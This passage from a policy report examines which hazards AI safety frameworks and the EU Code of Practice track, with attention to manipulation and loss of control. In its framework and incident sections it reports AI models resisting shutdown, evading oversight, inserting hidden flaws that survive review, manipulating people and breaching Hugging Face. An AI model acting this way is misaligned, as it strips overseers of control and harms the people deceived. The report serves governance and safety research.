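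*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the outcome as a compromise between people who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and people who wanted equal concern for fundamental rights. ALLAI welcomed it, but its claim that rights risks were no longer secondary is too generous. A provider must assess the four specified risks even if it considers them remote, but it can stop considering discrimination after a preliminary analysis. The Code also kept the capability test that CDT objected to, as one of three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk.

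The objections of spring 2025 probably helped restore the search. The civil-society letter had asked for a process of investigation and discovery, and the final text has one. The legislators' letter had political weight because member states and the Commission still had to judge whether the Code was adequate. The chairs say they incorporated feedback from civil society, but they don't credit anyone for this change. They could also have concluded on their own that a code that left rights risks optional was vulnerable, since the Act names fundamental rights.

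The search gives outsiders limited input. A provider must take account of relevant information from the AI Office, its scientific panel, and other initiatives that the Office has endorsed for this purpose. A group of clinicians or a human rights organisation without that endorsement would do better to persuade the AI Office than to write to the company. The Code repeats the loose wording of the Seoul commitments on the larger decision of whether to release a model. Each framework must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outside actors influence that decision.

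### Discrimination in hiring, step by step

Discrimination is a good test of the new process because it was on the required list until March 2025. Suppose many European employers use recruitment software built on the same model, and the model scores applicants lower if they write in a minority dialect. The example is invented, but its steps follow the Code.

The provider first lists discrimination as a candidate risk, because non-discrimination is among the examples it must draw on. It looks at research, incident reports, and what it knows about its own and similar models.

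It then checks the three essential characteristics. The impact on the EU market could be significant, since the software affects who gets a job. The harm can also spread at scale, because one flaw in the model reaches every employer that uses the software. The remaining characteristic, that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, is the difficult one, because the provider could say that hiring software discriminated long before advanced AI existed. CDT offers a reply, citing research which found that larger models could be more prejudiced against African-American English even though they understood the dialect better. If the provider found the same pattern in its own models, it would have a good reason to accept that the risk is linked to high-impact capabilities.

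The provider also considers six contributing characteristics, including whether the risk grows with the model's reach, how fast the harm happens and how hard it is to undo. Discrimination clearly grows with reach, but it happens more slowly than a cyberattack and can sometimes be undone, as when an employer reconsiders a rejected applicant. Under the Code, those last two points make discrimination less likely to qualify as a systemic risk but don't rule it out, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a tracked harm to be either instantaneous or irremediable. Slow harms, such as chatbots worsening mental-health crises, are therefore more likely to qualify under the Code.

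If the provider decides that the risk is systemic, it has to write scenarios for how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and say in advance what level of risk it would accept. For the four specified risks, it has to define tiers based on the model's capabilities, but for discrimination it can use another measure if tiers are unsuitable. It might set a maximum difference between the scores of equally qualified applicants who write in different dialects. It normally also needs outside evaluators, and it can release the model only after judging the risk acceptable.

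If the provider decides the risk is not systemic, none of these further steps apply. The provider must still submit a report to the AI Office, before the model goes on the market, explaining how it identified and assessed risks. The AI Office can therefore question a weak argument for leaving discrimination out. Job applicants and the groups that represent them may never see the argument, because the published version of the report can be a summary.

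### Who signed, and whether anyone has found a fifth risk

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to ALLAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the risk list. The short list may have helped persuade the companies that had threatened not to sign the second draft, but Meta still refused, saying that the Code could harm AI innovation in Europe. The Act still requires Meta to assess systemic risks, but Meta has not promised to treat these four as systemic.

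Among signatories, the Code most clearly affected OpenAI's list of risks. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet the European rules, and the framework covers the same four risks. The Code led OpenAI to add harmful manipulation and loss of control to a published list, which brought that list closer to those of other signatories. Other developers had their own reasons for adding manipulation, and Google DeepMind added it two months after the Code's final text appeared.

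It is harder to tell whether any provider has used the search to identify a fifth systemic risk. OpenAI's framework doesn't name one. A framework that mentions discrimination or child sexual exploitation would not settle the question, since Cohere listed both before the Code was finished. The best evidence would be in the reports that providers send to the AI Office, but ALLAI points out that companies may redact or summarise the versions they publish. A company could have assessed a fifth risk, or rejected every candidate with very little analysis, without outsiders knowing.

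Since August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand information and investigate a provider that has not searched properly for risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The four required risks could also change. The chairs recommended regular reviews of the Code with input from independent experts, for example every two years. The first review would then come in mid-2027, when supporters of a longer list could ask for discrimination to be required again.

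## Persuasion and manipulation on and off the lists

Harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four required risks, but developers have treated it much less consistently than weapons or cyberattacks in their own frameworks. Comparing how companies treat this hazard helps to separate what developers do on advice from what they do because a law requires it.

### OpenAI's first scale for persuasion

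In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked the risk that a model's writing or conversation could convince people to change their beliefs or act on them. It reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it usually takes much human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, and that a model could produce the same thing at almost no cost. The framework's risk scale therefore compared models with human persuaders.

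| Level | What the model can do | What worried OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Match a low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are everywhere |
| Medium | Match a typical newspaper op-ed or a conversation with an ordinary person | Scams, biased journalism and political campaigning |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Control of states, theft of secrets and interference with democracy |

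At the time, OpenAI promised to release only models that rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place. It would have had to withhold a model that still rated High for persuasion, just as it would one that still rated High for biological weapons.

The upper levels were hard to apply because there is no standard test for whether a chatbot is as persuasive as a national political figure. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative, but it had at least written down a scale and attached a consequence to it.

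### Why OpenAI dropped it

Version 2, from April 2025, removed persuasion from the tracked list and did not make it a research category. OpenAI said persuasion risks did not fit its criteria but did not say which of the five they failed to meet. It planned to handle these risks through its Model Spec (the published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

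OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It cited as examples its work with C2PA, a coalition that develops standards for recording where digital content came from, and its support for bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

Critics responded quickly. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the downgrade a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, objected that OpenAI was ignoring context, since persuasion could be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave less priority to risks just as their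 systems came closer to posing them.

An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the decision, calling terms of service a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion. The researcher said the risk was hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

Radsch's objection is about serious harm to individuals, and OpenAI could answer that its framework is for much larger harms. Bogen's objection is harder to answer, because OpenAI described Critical persuasion as a "powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", which surely meets any test of severity. OpenAI most likely excluded persuasion because it could not measure the risk well, or because it considered the harm slow and reversible. The second reason is weak at the Critical level, because people whom a model has thoroughly persuaded may see nothing to reverse and may resist attempts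 to change their minds.

The timing also suggests that outside advice had limited influence. OpenAI removed persuasion in version 2, published five weeks after the third draft of the EU Code had put harmful manipulation among the risks that every signatory would have to assess.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The change must happen over the course of people's interactions with the model and be reasonably expected to result in additional harm "at severe scale".

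Flynn and colleagues say the addition builds on the company's own research into how generative AI manipulates people. They also credit collaborations with experts in industry, academia and government for the update as a whole, without naming the experts. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

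The announcement does not mention the EU Code, which Google had signed by August, but the same update may show the Code's influence. Flynn and colleagues describe misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them, and the Code defines loss of control with the same three verbs. Google probably had the Code in mind, but it also had a research programme on manipulation, and the public evidence does not show which led to the new threshold.

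The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold and labels it exploratory. It does not define "severe scale" or list the high-stakes contexts. But if a model reaches the threshold, Google must develop safeguards, write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and get internal approval before an external release. The framework also recommends a particular level of security against theft of the model.

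Google recommends no stricter security than that because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself in other ways. OpenAI's criteria and its remarks about society suggest similar reasons for leaving persuasion out altogether. It seems better to use these reasons as Google did, to decide how strong the protection should be, because a slow harm can still be very large.

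The April version also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set one for CBRN and another for models that might evade oversight, but none for manipulation. A manipulation campaign that did significant but not severe harm would therefore fall below anything Google tracks in this framework.

### Back on a list, without tiers

OpenAI announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, describing it as focused on "specific regulatory obligations". The framework covers the same four risks as the Code. The framework's manipulation category includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes.

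OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for each of the other three categories, but for manipulation it is "still in the early stages of developing an approach". In its entry on risk tiers, it calls this approach "exploratory" and adds that "this risk tier" may change substantially, although it has not defined a tier for manipulation. It believes that many manipulation risks are "best addressed through system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring", rather than by testing models before release.

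For cyber offence, by contrast, OpenAI defines three tiers:

- Tier 1: the model helps about as much as public resources do, or gives material technical help with attacks that use known methods.
- Tier 2: the model gives small organisations a substantial boost, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.
- Tier 3: the model can attack hardened systems without human help, as Astra did.

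An evaluator can build a test for each of these, and OpenAI already had thresholds to work from. Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, as do the upper two tiers for biological weapons. OpenAI had no current persuasion threshold to copy because it had abandoned its persuasion scale a year earlier.

That explains only part of the gap. OpenAI also calls most of its approach to loss of control exploratory, yet it wrote three tiers for that risk, with examples such as a model inserting hidden flaws that survive expert review. It could have done the same for manipulation, starting from its four levels from 2023.

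The Code requires tiers for all four risks. OpenAI might have met this requirement for manipulation in the full framework it maintains for the Code, since it describes the published document as a summary of that framework. If so, it is odd that the summary includes the tiers for everything else.

### Which law requires which category

OpenAI says its framework is meant to satisfy two laws, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and, through the Code, the EU's AI Act. The California act, *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". A risk must meet both parts of the act's definition to count as catastrophic.

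The first part is met if the model materially contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The second is met if the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

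| OpenAI's category | Nearest part of California's definition | Nearest part of the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Cyberattacks by a model that no human meaningfully supervises | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks |
| CBRN | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | Enabling attacks or accidents |
| Loss of control | Evading control, or committing one of the four crimes unsupervised | Humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model |
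| Harmful manipulation | None | Strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs |

OpenAI's definition of loss of control starts with the Code's phrase about directing, modifying or shutting down a model, then adds California's list of crimes. Its definition of manipulation opens with "the strategic distortion of human behavior", which is nearly the Code's phrase, and takes nothing from California.

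Manipulation could come under California's law in one narrow way, because the statute counts "theft by false pretense" as theft. If an AI agent with no human supervision tricked a company's staff into transferring more than $1 billion, that would probably qualify. An influence campaign run by people with a model's help would not, because humans are directing it and swaying voters is not one of the four crimes. Even a fully automated campaign to change an election result would fall outside the definition unless it also involved one of the listed acts. The law separately requires companies to report certain incidents in which a model deceives its own developer, but that requirement concerns control of the model rather than public opinion.

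Of the two laws OpenAI names, only the European one explains why manipulation has its own category. OpenAI says its list of laws is incomplete, so another law could have contributed, but the wording borrowed from the Code makes it by far the most likely source.

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic also has two documents, a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework for regulators. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that the compliance framework covers harmful manipulation, along with cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control. The thresholds in the voluntary policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not manipulation. Anthropic studies election integrity separately.

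When Anthropic presented the same compliance framework earlier, in December 2025, as its response to California's law, it listed all of those categories except manipulation. Either Anthropic added manipulation later or it left the category out of an announcement about a law that doesn't require it. Both explanations suggest that the category came from Europe.

Google has not split its framework in this way. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the policy institute GovAI, tentatively welcomes this and considers the separate documents at Anthropic and OpenAI unnecessary. The difference matters for manipulation because Google includes it in its main process for deciding on releases, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic cover it only in their documents for regulators, which each company distinguishes from its own view of what best practice requires.

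Meta refused to sign the Code and did not cover manipulation in its 2025 framework. We would expect this if the Code were the reason other companies cover manipulation. But Meta is only one company, and it had not tracked persuasion before the Code existed either.

### What experiments can measure

Several large experiments suggest that developers can measure a good deal about manipulation before release, which would mean that relying on monitoring, as OpenAI does, is not the only sensible policy.

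The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, a team that included researchers at UK AISI. They ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, using 19 language models on 707 political issues. They had trained some of the models specifically to persuade. They then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

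Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of prompt up to 27%. These are relative increases, not the share of participants who changed their minds. Using larger models or tailoring messages to the individual had less effect. The training and prompting methods worked by getting models to find and use a lot of information quickly. Where they made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

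The result shows that researchers can measure persuasiveness precisely enough to compare training methods, which counts against the claim that the risk is too vague to test. It also suggests that a test of the ordinary released model may understate the danger, because a determined user could improve the prompts, or retrain the model if its weights are available. OpenAI's 2023 framework had already called for tests on versions adapted for each kind of misuse.

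The finding about size also somewhat supports OpenAI's argument about society. If a smaller model with the right training can be very persuasive, restricting a few frontier models will not prevent much manipulation. The finding also makes manipulation a poor fit for the Code, which is supposed to cover risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

Political persuasion differs from manipulation, however. A chatbot that changes someone's mind with accurate evidence may help them, and Goldman and Kahn mention research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, distinguishes manipulation as exploiting emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices. Hackenburg and colleagues' most persuasive models fit neither description neatly, because they relied on large amounts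 of information, some of it false.

Google DeepMind designed its own studies around that distinction. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, and King reports nine studies with more than 10,000 participants. Each study followed roughly the same steps:

1. Participants stated their initial attitude to a subject.
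2. The researchers randomly assigned them to material without AI, to a model with explicit instructions to manipulate them, or to a model that was steering them without such instructions.
3. Participants stated their attitude again and made a choice that showed whether their behaviour had changed, for example in a simulated investment.
4. The researchers explained the experiment to them.

The researchers measured both how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether it succeeded. Models used these tactics most when told to. They were least effective on health, which the researchers tested using preferences for dietary supplements, and success in one subject did not predict success in another. A single manipulation score could therefore be misleading, and a developer would need to test each setting it was worried about.

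Outsiders can also compare companies directly. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment from August 2025 that randomly assigned participants to models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The chatbots argued for immigration or against the minimum wage. Control participants watched an unrelated video or, for the minimum wage, saw a blank page. On immigration, a further group watched a human advocate for 30 to 60 seconds. The design is better for comparing models with each other than with people, because chatbot conversations could last up to 500 seconds and the human advocate could not reply to participants.

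None of these experiments come close to measuring severe harm. They record what people think or choose soon after a conversation, when nobody else is competing for their attention. An election campaign involves opponents, news coverage and friends who disagree, and its effect depends on how many people the message reaches. King warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Google's tests also leave out audio, video and AI agents, which the company plans to study next.

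But written tests in biology leave a similar gap, and OpenAI tracks biological risk anyway. It treats the scores as signs that a model may have reached a threshold, then gathers further evidence. It could treat persuasion experiments the same way.

A better objection is that recruiting thousands of people to test each model is slow, and OpenAI wants automated tests that keep up with frequent releases. But its Preparedness Framework already allows for occasional "deep dives", including laboratory studies in biology. A persuasion study with human participants could be another, especially when a company has changed its training in ways likely to affect how a model argues.

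Monitoring would still be necessary because it can detect a network of fake accounts that no laboratory study would reveal, and it shows what people actually do with a model. But it starts only after the model is available, so OpenAI cannot use it to learn beforehand whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last. OpenAI is right that monitoring deals with many influence operations, but this is a reason to add it to testing before release rather than replace the testing with it.

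### A working category or an entry on a list?

The law has so far led OpenAI to do little more than add manipulation to its list. The company has published no level of manipulation that would lead it to delay a model, and its tests of GPT-6.2 still followed the three older categories. Its public commitment on manipulation is weaker than its voluntary one of 2023, which set four levels and barred the release of models above the second.

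Google has something closer to a working category, with a threshold, a testing method and a required response. King says the company bases its testing of models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on these evaluations. The threshold is too vague for an outsider to check, and the law may have had little influence on it. Anthropic describes a tiered system for the risks in its compliance framework, so a signatory can evidently go further than OpenAI has in public.

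The entry gives the AI Office grounds to ask OpenAI why three of its required risks have tiers and the fourth has none, and whether monitoring is an adequate substitute. California law requires OpenAI to justify material changes to its framework, which it has promised to reassess at least once a year. OpenAI would not have to invent a method before the next reassessment, because Google has released the materials that other researchers need to repeat its studies.

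## The International AI Safety Report as an outside catalogue of hazards

Harmful manipulation is also one of eight hazards in the latest edition of the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the science on general-purpose AI. Its list is broader than most developers' and includes effects on jobs and on people's ability to think for themselves. Unlike the EU Code, the report places no duties on anyone, so it can change a developer's list only if the developer finds the evidence convincing or someone with more power acts on it.

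### Who commissions it and who writes it

The countries at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 agreed to support an independent report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier* (2023). The government took inspiration for the report's guiding principles from bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments.

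Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) came out in time for the Seoul summit that May. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The field was moving too quickly for an annual report to keep up, so the team added two shorter updates in October and November 2025, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

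Several groups contribute to each edition:

- The chair, Bengio, has ultimate responsibility for the report.
- The writers, more than 30 people in 2026, decide the content together with the chair.
- An expert advisory panel, which governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate, gives technical feedback. Its members also promote the findings at home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page.
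- Reviewers from civil society and industry comment on a draft. The 18 companies that did so in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- UK AISI and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, run the secretariat. Britain agreed to keep providing it until the countries find a long-term international home, the UK government (2025) explains.

Thirty countries nominated panel members for the first full edition, but 29 did for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, did not nominate anyone for the 2026 report. Its previous nominee came from the Commerce Department, which also houses the American testing institute.

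The International AI Safety Report does not recommend policies. This probably makes it easier for governments to support, since China and the United States could both nominate experts in 2025 without agreeing on regulation. It also leaves governments to resolve what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench ineffective rules, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. The report states that including a hazard does not imply that it is likely, severe or in need of policy action, so listing a hazard is not a request that developers track it.

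### Eight hazards and the evidence for them

Bengio and colleagues describe the strength of the evidence in words rather than on a fixed scale. The table summarizes their assessment, which is based on research published before December 2025.

| Hazard | What it covers | Evidence as of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and crime | Fraud, blackmail, sexual images made without consent | Many documented cases, but little systematic data on how common they are |
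| Influence and manipulation | Changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness | Strong in experiments; little sign of widespread effects outside them |
| Cyberattacks | Finding software flaws, writing malicious code | Strong that attackers use AI; unclear whether AI has made attacks more frequent or severe |
| Biological and chemical risks | Help with developing weapons | Models match experts on many tests; the effect on real attackers is very uncertain |
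| Reliability | False information, faulty code, bad medical advice | Documented harm; few standard tests for AI agents |
| Loss of control | AI systems operating outside anyone's control | Early signs in laboratories; experts disagree about the likelihood |
| Labour market | Job losses, lower wages, changing demand for skills | Mixed; no overall effect on employment in American and Danish studies, but declines for young workers in exposed jobs |
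| Human autonomy | Weaker critical thinking, over-reliance on AI, emotional dependence | Early and mixed, with few long-term studies |

The strength of the evidence for a hazard poorly predicts whether developers list it. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Nothing as severe as the report's loss-of-control scenarios has happened, yet far more developers list loss of control than such images. This choice is defensible because their frameworks are for very large harms, but it means better documentation of a common harm won't necessarily get it onto a list.

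Some of these assessments are already out of date. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. That summer, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, and the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body established by the General Assembly, examined the incident. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find it reassuring that people had stopped this incident.

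### A narrower catalogue, closer to developers' lists

Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) covered 13 hazards. The 2026 edition stopped treating six of them as separate subjects and added human autonomy. It also widened "manipulation of public opinion" to cover the manipulation of individuals, including by chatbots whose makers did not intend it.

The 2026 edition also summarises 12 developers' safety frameworks as they stood in late 2025. The last column shows how many of these frameworks cover each hazard. The count includes partial matches, such as Cohere's entry on malware and Anthropic's entry on cyber operations, which Anthropic was still assessing.

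| Hazard | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition | Frameworks (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | 11 |
| Loss of control, or a close equivalent | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| AI-generated content and crime | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Reliability | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Labour market | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Human autonomy | No | Yes | 0 |
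| Bias or discrimination | Yes | No | 2 |
| Dependence on a few companies' models | Yes | Only as an obstacle to managing risk | 0 |
| Privacy, copyright, environment, global research divide | Yes | No | 0 |
| AI research automation | Not separately | Not separately | 6 |
| Nuclear or radiological weapons | No | No | 6 |

Labour effects and human autonomy are the two hazards in the current report that none of the frameworks covers. The single entries for crime and reliability both belong to Cohere, which lists child sexual exploitation and insecure code. (OpenAI and Anthropic have since covered manipulation and loss of control in their documents for regulators, so the counts for those two are now too low.)

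Developers also list hazards that the report leaves out. Six frameworks cover the automation of AI research, which Bengio and colleagues treat as something that could hasten a loss of control rather than as a separate hazard. NVIDIA and Cohere list discrimination, which no longer has its own section in the report.

The International AI Safety Report narrowed its catalogue to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This narrower scope is meant to complement the work of the UN panel, which covers broader concerns. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 has seven domains, including human rights, the economy, the environment and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

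That division of work is sensible, but it changes how the Safety Report can influence developers. Its new focus resembles the EU Code's capability test, and most of the hazards it dropped were on no developer's list. The report's catalogue therefore became more like the developers' lists without any developer having to add a hazard.

### Has anyone used it to add a hazard?

No new category on a developer's list can be traced to the report. OpenAI credits Meta, METR and legal requirements instead, and Google DeepMind points to its own research on manipulation. The report may still have had some influence, because several companies read its drafts and companies rarely explain where a category came from.

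OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's decisions about manipulation suggest that any such influence was modest. Both companies had access to the January 2025 edition, which covered the manipulation of public opinion. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion less than three months later, while Google DeepMind added manipulation in September 2025. Google DeepMind reviewed both that edition and the next, but OpenAI reviewed only the later one.

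The clearest documented use of the report is in the EU Code. When its chairs drew up the December 2024 list, they considered whether a hazard was recognized in documents such as the report's interim edition. But every hazard they required in that draft was already required in the November draft, so the report supported existing categories. The chairs may have consulted it for the November draft too, but even if they did, they could have taken cyberattacks and weapons from the companies' frameworks.

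Coverage in the report also did not guarantee that a hazard stayed on the Code's list. The report's first full edition, published in January 2025, had a section on bias, but in March the Code's chairs made discrimination an optional item.

National governments have circulated the findings. For example, a page from Australia's industry department summarises the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and names the Australian contributors. The page presents the report as information for policymakers and does not propose a new category of risk based on it.

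Developers' influence on the report is easier to show than the report's influence on developers. Its chart comparing models with experts on weapons-related tests uses results from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and its section on biology describes the extra safeguards that all three introduced in 2025. If one of these companies cited the report to justify tracking biological weapons, it would partly be citing its own work.

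The International AI Safety Report notes that existing frameworks give less emphasis to some prominent risks, such as unlawful surveillance and intimate images made without consent. This is the closest it comes to criticising the lists, and in keeping with its mandate, it does not recommend that companies add either risk.

### Should a company track everything in it?

Developers have a good reason not to adopt the whole catalogue. It is meant mainly for governments, which have powers over employment and education that companies lack. A developer's safety framework depends on testing individual models against thresholds.

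Testing a model and withholding it if necessary doesn't work for labour effects. Bengio and colleagues caution that tests on realistic work tasks may not predict what happens to jobs or wages, which also depend on how quickly firms adopt AI and whether new kinds of work appear. A company that withheld a model to protect the job market would also achieve little if its competitors released theirs.

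The argument is much weaker for AI-generated abuse, because a developer can test directly whether its model will produce sexual images of a real person. It can also filter sexual content out of the training data, which the report describes as an increasingly effective way to make such images harder to produce. The lack of a test therefore cannot explain why most frameworks omit this hazard, and the small scale of each case is a likelier reason.

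Human autonomy is a harder case. In one clinical study, doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after working with it for three months. That decline depends on how a hospital uses the tool, so a model developer could hardly set a threshold for it.

Developers have more control over chatbots' effects on mental health, which the report discusses under the same heading. OpenAI has found signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people. But the figure counts vulnerable people who use ChatGPT, and according to the report there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. A threshold based on that figure would mostly measure ChatGPT's popularity. A better one might be based on the model's behaviour, such as how often it encourages a simulated user's delusions.

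Developers have not always required a threshold before including a hazard. Half of the 12 frameworks cover loss of control or something close to it, even though Bengio and colleagues list the difficulty of setting a threshold for it among the main gaps in the evidence. OpenAI's framework for regulators includes manipulation without any published tiers.

For hazards that don't suit a threshold, developers could still promise to share data. The International AI Safety Report says that researchers know little about which occupations use AI and have limited access to real conversations with chatbots. Developers hold much of this information and could publish more of it, with protections for users' privacy, without making a model's release depend on the results.

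### The same people in several channels

Bengio has also chaired the EU Code's working group on technical safeguards, and now co-chairs the UN panel. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the Code's governance group, was a senior adviser on both full editions of the report. Other contributors connect it to organisations that test models or advise developers:

- Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, which helped to write G42's framework, led one of the 2026 chapters.
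- Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research was one of the writers, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, was an informal reviewer. The section on loss of control draws on Apollo's experiments.
- Kobi Hackenburg, whose persuasion study supplies some of the evidence on manipulation, was also an informal reviewer.
- UK AISI both tests developers' models and helps to run the secretariat.

Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and it can be useful because the people who ran an experiment know its weaknesses best. The contributors also disagree with one another, and the report includes the views of experts who consider loss of control implausible.

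Because these channels overlap, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears. If the Safety Report, the EU Code and Apollo all treat loss of control as a serious hazard, a developer has fewer than three independent sources for that view. Whether the sources rely on different evidence matters more than how many of them agree.

For example, the UN panel's work on the Hugging Face incident gives three conditions for loss of control that closely match the three factors in the February report. Bengio helps to lead both bodies, so their agreement adds little support for the analysis. But the incident itself was new evidence from a real system, and it would be equally strong evidence if someone unconnected to either body had described it.

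## Civil society, clinicians and the public as proposers of broader lists

The International AI Safety Report added risks to human autonomy to its catalogue in 2026, but outsiders had raised much the same concern in October 2023, when Anthropic was the only leading developer with a published framework. That month, a coalition of companies and civil society groups listed over-reliance on AI as a risk, and it ranked first in a survey of 1,000 Americans.

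### A list that companies helped to write

Partnership on AI (PAI) is a non-profit coalition of technology companies, academics, civil society groups and media organisations. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) puts 16 risks on one chart. Some, such as help with bioweapons and automated cyberattacks, also appear in developers' frameworks. Others include discrimination, surveillance, sexual images made without consent, environmental damage, effects on jobs, and the treatment of the workers who label training data. One entry covers people who use a model unsafely because they treat it as human or trust it too much. The chart leaves out loss of control.

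The guidance contains 22 guidelines, including human rights due diligence and disclosure of severe risks to the labour market. A company selects its type of model and release, and all 22 apply to a frontier model with restricted access. Which guidelines apply therefore depends on how capable and how widely available the model is, rather than on a threshold for each hazard. A company could follow the advice on discrimination without deciding how much discrimination would stop a release.

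The working group included people from Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with research and civil society organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Partnership on AI says the text does not represent the views of the contributors or their employers. The companies' involvement shows that they knew about these risks, but it does not show that they agreed to track them.

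OpenAI's first framework came out two months after the guidance. The guidance probably had little influence on the hazards in it, because outsiders had tested GPT-4 for weapons and cyber risks before drafting of the guidance formally began in April 2023.

It is easier to find outside proposals that companies later adopted on disclosure than on which hazards to track. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviews 13 providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The leading providers had made significant progress on sharing how people use their models, but only moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations. The public still doesn't know how common most harms are. Providers also prioritized feedback about security over feedback about broader safety concerns.

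Other civil society proposals have had less effect. The Center for American Progress recommended that AI developers adopt safeguards for products that other companies build on their models. Six months later, a review of six major developers found that none had made the recommended changes, according to the group's *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says*.

### From a list to a benchmark

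MLCommons, an industry association with roots in benchmarks of computing speed, went a step further and built a test for its list. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe 12 hazards in three groups:

- physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
- non-physical: other crimes, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy or intellectual property
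- contextual: sexual content and specialised advice, which may be harmless in one product and harmful in another

Anyone could join the working group, which chose the hazards by consensus. Contributors included staff of Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere, as well as researchers from a Stanford laboratory for mental health innovation.

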